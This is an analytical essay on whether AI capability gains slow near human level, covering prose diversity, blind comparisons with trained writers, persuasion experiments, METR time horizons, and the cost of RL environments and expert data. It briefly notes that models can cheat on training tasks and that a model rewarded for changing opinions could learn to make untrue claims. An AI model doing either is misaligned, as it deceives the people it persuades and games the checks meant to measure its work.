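Training towards a single score can also make a model's writing less varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had models answer each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times. They compared the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A similarity of 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning. For 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

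Different models' answers also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. When asked about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, though a smaller group of answers was about a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to look alike. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much more repetitive the models are than people.

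Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, compared with 90.2 per cent in a set of answers from the original study. The rest used many other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, which suggests that a model can often produce the rarer ideas but seldom does so by default.

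Repetition matters for depth in two ways. A writer who uses the river four times in five is not at the top of the craft, however well each sentence reads. Repetition also makes further training harder, because a judge can pick out an original draft only if the model has written one.

### Models against trained writers

To compare models directly with skilled people, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked their 28 trained writers for passages of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content, and could take as long as they liked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

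For each of 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except the passages the test was based on. Readers compared the texts without knowing who had written them.

| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI text | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
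| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The figures for fine-tuned models are the study's estimates, and those for prompted models are calculated from its published odds ratios. These ratios make the differences look larger than they are. The study describes a six- to eight-fold preference among trained writers for human work over prompted models' work, but these writers chose the human text only about two and a half to three times as often as the models' text.

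Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict at a median cost of 81 dollars per author, including the generation of 100,000 words, so the prompted models clearly did not lack compute. Models of authors with larger collected works did no better, so more text did not help within the range tested. The training data seems to have mattered because it was the right kind. Fine-tuning also removed habits that trained readers disliked, such as clichés, and detection software recognised 97 per cent of the prompted texts as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4o probably had much of the necessary skill already, and training on a small amount of excellent prose brought it out.

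This is good evidence that models can write better than a trained writer, at least in short imitations, but much weaker evidence that they can write better than the best people. The model was trained on the author's complete works while the human writers had 20 passages, and nobody compared its writing with the author's own. The fine-tuned models contributed only 30 passages, each paired with three human ones. Writing 450 words from a supplied outline also doesn't test whether a writer can invent a plot and sustain it for 300 pages.

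Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a later blind quiz in The New York Times, in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. With so many readers, chance can't explain the result, but the choice of passages could. The result is also close to what Chakrabarty and colleagues found for prompted models among general readers, who were the group least sensitive to the faults that trained writers noticed.

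### Models against debaters and fundraisers

The evidence is stronger where researchers can measure the writing's effect on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

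The human side included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some practised against the AI that had beaten them and then returned for a second round.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
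|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against professional fundraisers to win donations to Save the Children, a charity their firm had represented for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

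AI was clearly better than skilled people at winning the argument, but most of its advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it matched some of the best debaters in the world but did not surpass them. Whether this counts as depth depends on whether the task is to write the best short message or to win the argument.

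The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

A measurable outcome can still be the wrong one to train for. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was weaker when only accurate claims were counted, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. If a developer rewarded a model for changing people's opinions, the model could learn to make more claims whether or not they were true. That would be over-optimisation even though the verifier measured persuasion correctly.

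### Can judges improve without better human judgement?

People can recognise good writing that they couldn't have produced. A reader who has never written a story can prefer one novelist to another. A judge that learns from readers' preferences could therefore guide a model past the level of human writers, until readers can no longer tell which text is better. Readers have already preferred some passages by the fine-tuned models to passages by trained writers.

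Models can also do some of the judging. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model for stories largely on preferences from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, keeping only pairs on which several models strongly agreed. If a model judge is about as reliable as an average reader, as it was for the retold stories, a developer can collect far more judgements from models than from people.

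For persuasion and practical explanation, developers need more readers, but those readers don't need better judgment. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts at mathematics and coding problems. The same number of attempts with human readers would take 1.2 million hours if each lasted 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the persuasion experiments. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their least skilled persuaders, this would cost about £15 million, which a large developer could afford. The signal would be much noisier than a software test, though, because whether a person changes their mind depends on many things besides the text.

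The argument against relying on model judges is that they tend to make the same mistakes. *HoWToBench* (2026) found that five model judges of writing agreed fairly well with one another (correlations above 0.5), but some agreed very poorly with human experts. Keeping only the pairs on which models agree would therefore preserve their shared biases. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that model judges matched people least well when the answers were similar in quality or the raters disagreed. These cases matter most once a model writes competently, because it no longer produces obviously bad drafts.

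People also still seem to be better at deciding what to test. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built tests for other AI agents, and model judges checked the quality of each test. Working alone, the agent produced a test so easy that the agent's own underlying model scored 90 out of 100. That model still scored 84.4 on the test the agent built after a one-sentence human instruction about what to test, but only 43.5 on the one it built with detailed human instructions and a selection of source material. These tests measured research skills, not prose, but a rubric is also a test, and the medical rubrics failed because of what their designers had left out.

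On this evidence, developers can probably train better judges without better experts wherever the goal is a reaction from ordinary readers, as in advertising, fundraising and much popular fiction. The case is weaker for literary prose, because general readers and trained writers gave opposite verdicts on the same prompted texts. A judge trained on the general readers' verdicts would have approved of the clichés. It would have needed the trained writers' judgements, or the books they admire, to learn what they objected to.

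## Have gains slowed as models reached human level?

According to the forecast, a given increase in compute should add less and less skill as a model approaches human competence. Whether this has happened depends partly on how skill is measured. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, the share of human competitors that OpenAI's models outranked rose by 51 percentage points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, by 27 from o1-preview to o1, and by only 11 from o1 to an early version of o3, which outranked nearly all of them. By this measure, progress slowed sharply near the top. Over the same three steps, however, the models' contest ratings rose by 450, 415 and 1,051 points, so the last step was the largest.

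The percentages had to level off because a model can't outrank more than 100 per cent of its competitors. Ratings have no such limit, so they are the better scale here, but they don't measure skill in equal steps either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. If he is right, we can say whether gains slowed on a particular scale, but not in any absolute sense.

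### Why scores flatten near 100 per cent

The formula behind chess ratings also gives a simple model of a test:

share of questions answered correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−(skill − difficulty)))

Suppose a model starts two units below the difficulty of a test and gains one unit of skill every year. Its yearly scores will be 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The annual gain shrinks from 23 points in the middle to 3 at the end, although the model's skill grows at a constant rate.

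Progress is similarly hard to see when scores are very low. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a test in which AI agents took on freelance projects such as product design, data analysis and scientific writing. Judges found only 2.5 per cent of the best agent's work acceptable. By the formula, an improvement that would raise a score from 50 to 73 per cent would raise this one only to about 6.5 per cent.

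Faulty questions lower the ceiling on scores further. If the answer key is wrong for one question in twenty, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 per cent, and later models will seem to have stalled there.

The forecast is also hard to check because it is about gains per unit of compute, and developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Most records show skill by release date instead. If developers increase compute at a steady rate, slower gains by date mean slower gains per unit of compute. But gains could stay steady by date while falling per unit of compute if developers add compute at an increasing rate.

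### The forecast beside the record

The code figures in the table below come from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The figures for mathematics and prose come from Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

| | What the forecast predicts | What happened | Why the evidence is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Smaller gains as models approach skilled programmers | The length of task that models could complete doubled about every 7 months from 2019, and about every 3 months from 2024 | The tasks are self-contained, and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
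| Mathematics | Smaller gains as models approach skilled mathematicians | A test whose mathematics questions defeated most models in 2020 was nearly solved by 2024 | The test could not register further progress |
| Prose | Smaller gains as models approach skilled writers | OpenAI's models beat professionals at office tasks in about 10% of comparisons, and in 35% a year later | Much of the work was not prose, and two measurements are too few for a trend |

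The mathematics questions were part of MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The test covers roughly undergraduate knowledge, so the scores show that progress did not stall below that level, but they aren't evidence about progress closer to the level of research mathematicians.

### How long a coding task can a model complete?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks in human time, so a model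 with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
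| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR's January figures show the horizon doubling every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. If training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months. In that time, the horizon would grow eight- or ninefold at the average pace since 2019, and more than a hundredfold at the pace since 2024. By this measure, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute rose as models took on longer tasks, contrary to the forecast that it would fall. Compute was not the only cause, since developers also improved their methods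 and began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models were crossing this easier range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, at the end of 2024. Above 30 minutes, difficulty again rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the growth after o1 is better evidence of continued progress.

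That later growth is hard to measure precisely. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the central estimates imply a doubling about every four months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its range, the doubling time was between seven and eight months, and if it is at the top, two months. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even the slowest of these rates is close to the average since 2019, so there is no sign of a marked slowdown up to February 2026, though the estimates are too imprecise to show whether progress sped up.

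After that, models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The results also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it expanded the original set of 170, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

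METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update as evidence of rapid progress that is becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that performance was weaker on work that calls for judgement.

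Steady exponential growth does not rule out a later ceiling. METR sees no sign of levelling off in its data, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. If someone fits an S-shaped curve before growth starts to slow, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The time horizon also can't show that a model is better than people, because it relies on measured times from tasks that people have completed. A model that solved all of those tasks would have matched the professionals, perhaps at greater speed. Contest ratings are more useful because they rank models against the best human programmers. The early o3 rating makes a slowdown at ordinary professional level unlikely, at least on short, exactly specified problems.

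### Is there a comparable record for prose?

A good way to track progress in prose would be for the same kind of readers to compare each new model's writing with that of the same human writers, without knowing which was which. The closest long-running comparison is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, which include writing legal briefs, preparing slides and forecasting sales. Expert graders compare the models' work with human work without knowing who produced each.

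OpenAI's share of wins rose from 10 to 35 per cent in about a year. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance across nearly all the sectors tested, and it matched or beat people at much of editors' work. Progress does not seem to have stalled below human level. But these results may not reflect the quality of the writing, since a grader may prefer a model's sales forecast for its arithmetic, or find a report useful even though it is dull to read.

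OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The tasks differ from those in the original GDPval, so we can't compare this gain with the earlier results to tell whether progress slowed. OpenAI also calls the new model's writing "more direct and specific", but this is the company's description of its own product.

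There is little evidence on whether gains in creative prose have slowed, beyond the metaphors about time. Newer models compared time to a river somewhat less often, which suggests a little more variety but doesn't show whether the metaphors improved. The blind comparisons between models and trained writers were made only once, with one generation of models, so they don't show a trend.

Detecting small improvements in prose would take many comparisons. If readers preferred one model's stories to a professional's 50 per cent of the time and its successor's 55 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 1,600 independent comparisons per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 28 trained writers, the number Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited, each would have to judge nearly 60 pairs of stories per model, and one person's judgements are not fully independent.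 The existing series is too weak to show whether progress in prose has slowed, sped up or continued at the same pace.

METR's November update provides some evidence about work that is hard to check. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Still, the best grade for evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, so models improved at this task even without an exact verifier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

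### Do models improve as quickly at real work?

Benchmarks may exaggerate progress because they mostly consist of tasks that a computer can score. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

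Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict METR's chart. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's tests would suggest.

OpenAI's two sets of success rates allow a rough check. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, we can fit the kind of curve METR uses to each month's results. The task length at which agents succeed half the time then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These 80 per cent figures are rough because they lie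 far below the range of the data, but they suggest that people may disagree about the pace of progress at the same company because agents became much more likely to complete tasks that take a few hours while remaining unreliable on short ones.

On METR's tests, by contrast, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. Real requests are often unclear, which may partly explain the difference. If one request in ten is impossible as stated, an agent must complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam allows for this in his estimate for OpenAI and still finds a large gap.

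METR's task lengths are also based on how long the tasks took people without background knowledge of them. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who knows the project. A task that METR rates at two hours may therefore take a company's own researcher much less time. Naam expects a difference of up to tenfold, which would explain a good part of the gap but not all of it.

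*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, which would distort the company's series. The success rate will understate the improvement if researchers assign harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit the agents.

Models still fall well short of a good employee on much real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for its employees, including the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capability. A single test like this measures how far models have to go, not whether they are improving more slowly as they get closer. OpenAI's results for longer tasks suggest that models were still improving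 quickly in late 2026.

### Did developers keep up the pace by putting in more?

Steady progress over time would be weaker evidence against the forecast if sustaining it required compute to grow ever faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks examining internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

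If training compute grew at the same rate as before, each tenfold increase now came with nearly twice the previous gain on this index, the opposite of what the forecast predicts. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80 per cent.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement and offers little evidence about prose. METR also thought progress before the acceleration might have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community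 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

AI assistance also makes the forecast harder to test. If models help researchers find better training methods, those methods could make up for a shortage of human data. Results could then keep improving at the same pace even if data is running short as forecast.

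### Why might code improve faster than prose?

The explanation closest to the forecast is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. This fits the strong results in contest programming and the weaker ones in judging arguments, but it fits OpenAI's breakdown of its own research less well. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running models efficiently, even though such code is comparatively easy to verify. The coding tasks may have been harder, but a verifier alone evidently did not make the agents reliable.

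Developers may also have put less effort into prose. Transformer suggests that models do well at software because AI companies want to automate their own work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still had work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in later releases. The blogger thezvi includes the remark in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a critical review that found most users' feedback was negative. Altman was talking about more than writing, but his remark shows that a model's intelligence and manner can improve at different rates because of what a company chooses to work on. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o are stronger evidence, because they won over the trained writers so cheaply that the original model's weak prose can hardly have been the best it could produce.

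Some of the gap may come from how people measure progress. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tests are "unrealistic" because a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR itself found that coding agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. If researchers judged code as strictly as an editor judges an essay, models' coding results would look less impressive. Scores might still rise just as fast, since a stricter standard can lower every model's score without changing the trend.

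Models may also lack information that the human has. On GDPval, they did best when the instructions contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants. Much writing also depends on preferences that aren't stated. An editor who asks for a piece "in our usual style" may have twenty years of back issues in mind, but the model has only the request, and more training on human prose would not teach it what this editor likes.

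Finally, companies can slow down on purpose. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow work on new models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Documented working weeks on safety by OpenAI researchers also rose by 77 per cent between January and September. Decisions like these could flatten gains plotted by date even if data were plentiful. But they would probably affect code and prose alike, so they are a poor explanation for the difference between the two.

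## What limits developers now: data, compute or experts' time?

A developer with a task and a verifier can use compute to make training data. If a model solves a coding task once in 50 attempts, 1,000 attempts will yield about 20 correct programs, and running the tests will identify them without anyone reading the code.

A task yields useful training data only while its difficulty suits the model. Once the model solves the task almost every time, further attempts teach it little, and the developer needs a harder task with a verifier that still works. People no longer have to write the answers, but they still have to set the questions and decide what counts as a right answer, which in many fields only an expert can do.

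### From the expert to the training run

Barber and Denain, in an article for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, but demand is now growing for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Building such an environment starts with someone who knows the job. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a legal environment for which lawyers from leading firms write up a scenario from one of their real projects, then outline all its messages, emails and files.

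Engineers build the setting in which the model will work, often a copy of a website or an office program. SemiAnalysis reports that a copied website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a good copy of a complex product, such as the office messaging program Slack, costs around $300,000.

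A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, each with its own instructions and verifier, which builders call a grader. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Developers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

The builders also have to find out whether a model can cheat on a task and how often it succeeds without cheating. Closing the loopholes takes many rounds. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer. A developer might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

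Estimates of the compute cost of training on each task differ widely. One guess discussed on Redwood Research's blog was that a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. A reader replied that developers probably want about 100 training steps with 100 attempts in each. At the same price per attempt, those 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, puts the compute at about $2,400 per task.

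If Mechanize is right, cheaper tasks can cost a developer more overall. For example, one supplier might charge 500 dollars a task and get 40 per cent of them wrong, while another charges 1,000 dollars and gets 10 per cent wrong. If the developer finds the faults only after training, each usable task costs about 4,800 dollars from the first supplier and 3,800 dollars from the second, including training.

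According to one founder, finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a smaller AI company worried about contractors who have a language model write the tasks for them. Managing and checking this work requires experienced supervisors, and a developer can't get more supervisors by adding chips.

### What developers spend

Developers don't publish what they spend on data. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the race for training data, gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of over 10 billion dollars in total for 2025. Spending on compute is better documented. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026. Citing that filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute in the first half of the year,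 nearly four times as much as a year earlier.

| | Billions of dollars | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data, all developers, 2025 | over 10 | Guess by investors and insiders |
| RL environments, Anthropic, year from September 2025 | over 1 | Plan under discussion, from a press report |
| Research compute, Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | Press report |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 5.9 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware from the filing |
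| Research compute, OpenAI, 2026 | about 19 | Projection |
| All compute, OpenAI, 2026 | about 50 | Commitment, according to Epoch AI |

Barber and Denain give the figures for RL environments and for OpenAI's research compute. The figure for Anthropic in 2025 is Epoch AI's reading of press reports, and the total for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's data on who uses AI chips.

The estimate of 10 billion dollars looks high for a company of Anthropic's size. *Feeding the machine* attributes most of the money to about five companies, or roughly 2 billion each if they spent equally. Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about 9.7 billion dollars, including 6.8 billion for research compute and serving customers. That left 2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries, marketing and data, so Anthropic probably spent well under 2 billion on data. Larger companies may have spent more.

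Suppliers' revenues are also a poor guide to what developers pay for expert work. Mercor, which hires out experts, reportedly had annualized sales of about $2 billion by mid-2026, and Surge AI had about $1 billion. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's report that these sums considerably overstate developers' spending on experts, because they include the suppliers' margins, ordinary crowd work and sales to other customers.

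Compute takes the larger share of spending. If Anthropic spent 1 billion dollars on RL environments over a year, or half a billion in six months, it spent about twelve times as much on compute for training, research and internal use.

Some of that compute also goes into making data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research, and no outsider knows the split. Transformer mentions guesses that data generation takes about 20 per cent of compute. That share of OpenAI's research compute for 2026 would be nearly 4 billion dollars. Even a good estimate would depend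 on what counts as data generation, because a model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data during the final run.

Spending on data can be low even when good data is scarce, so these sums don't show that data is plentiful. A developer will move money from compute to data as long as an extra dollar of data improves the model more, but only if it can buy more good data. If good tasks take months to make and few people can supervise the work, spending on data stays low however much the developer wants it. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue expects developers eventually to invest as much in data as in compute, with hundreds of billions of dollars going to data.

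Compute is scarce too. In its filing, Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained" because customers want more than it can supply. It runs training, research and customers' requests on the same pool of machines, so its researchers can't use the chips that are serving customers.

### Is better data the main source of progress?

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data and used more compute to produce it. He doubts that developers have learned to train models on much less data. He considers reinforcement learning a way of making synthetic data.

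The model has to find a good solution in some of its attempts, so Patel thinks developers need experts' worked examples in every skill they want to teach. He points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge AI for people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. Developers can accept this inefficiency because a trained model uses the skill in billions of sessions.

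Patel also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't see its developer's training settings or small design improvements. If those settings and improvements were the main source of progress, he argues, competitors would take longer to catch up.

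Developers certainly copy each other's models. For example, Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But if a model wrote better code because of a better training method rather than better data, competitors could collect that code just as easily. So although the short lag shows that skill is easy to copy, we can't tell from it whether the skill came from data or from methods.

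Competitors can also catch up without copying any answers. Denain and Wu mention published papers, rumours, working out from a model's behaviour how its developer built it, and learning that something is possible. They reasoned that a company which learns from the leaders needs fewer experiments and should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent when its video models are excluded, though that adjustment somewhat understates it. The comparison covers three companies and has wide margins of error, so it can't establish how the followers keep up.

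The experiments on pretraining methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025 are better evidence for Patel's main claim, but they used very small models and left out reinforcement learning.

### How much can a model learn from one attempt?

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the information in text with that in a test result. He measures it in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the next token, so Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 new bits.

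An attempt graded only as a pass or a fail gives the model at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt is. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord guesses that a long software task takes a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that this kind of training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

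Dwarkesh Patel adds in another post that even 1 bit is a best case. If a model is right with probability p, seeing the right answer gives it −log₂ p bits, while learning only whether it passed gives it, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| How often the model is right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| Once in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
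| Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel reads the scaling laws as implying that raising a model's success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from one in 100 to one in ten. The model therefore learns very little from passes and fails for most of the climb from a very low success rate. This helps explain why buyers of RL environments want a success rate of 2 or 3 per cent before they start, and why they still need experts' examples to reach it.

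Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, that a model may not use all the information it gets, and that a grader can give partial credit. Some bits are also worth more than others. Whether a program works matters much more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, bases a reply on this last point. A few hundred or a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly, and strong gains often appear after ten steps. Beren suggests that nearly everything a model learns in pretraining is noise for a given task, whereas every bit it learns from reinforcement learning is about succeeding at that task. As evidence, the post claims that developers gain less from fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts than from reinforcement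 learning, although fine-tuning gives the model something to learn from every token.

That comparison doesn't isolate the cause. GRPO also reinforces every token of a successful attempt, but it makes failed attempts less likely too, which may explain its advantage. Beren calls the whole account speculative.

Beren still agrees with Ord and Patel that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way from what it already knows, so it couldn't teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore add *mid-training*, a stage in which the model learns from examples similar to the work it will later practise. Beren also says that current methods don't lead models to discover very unfamiliar approaches, so developers compensate with better examples. Even on the more favourable view of reinforcement learning, somebody has to supply those examples.

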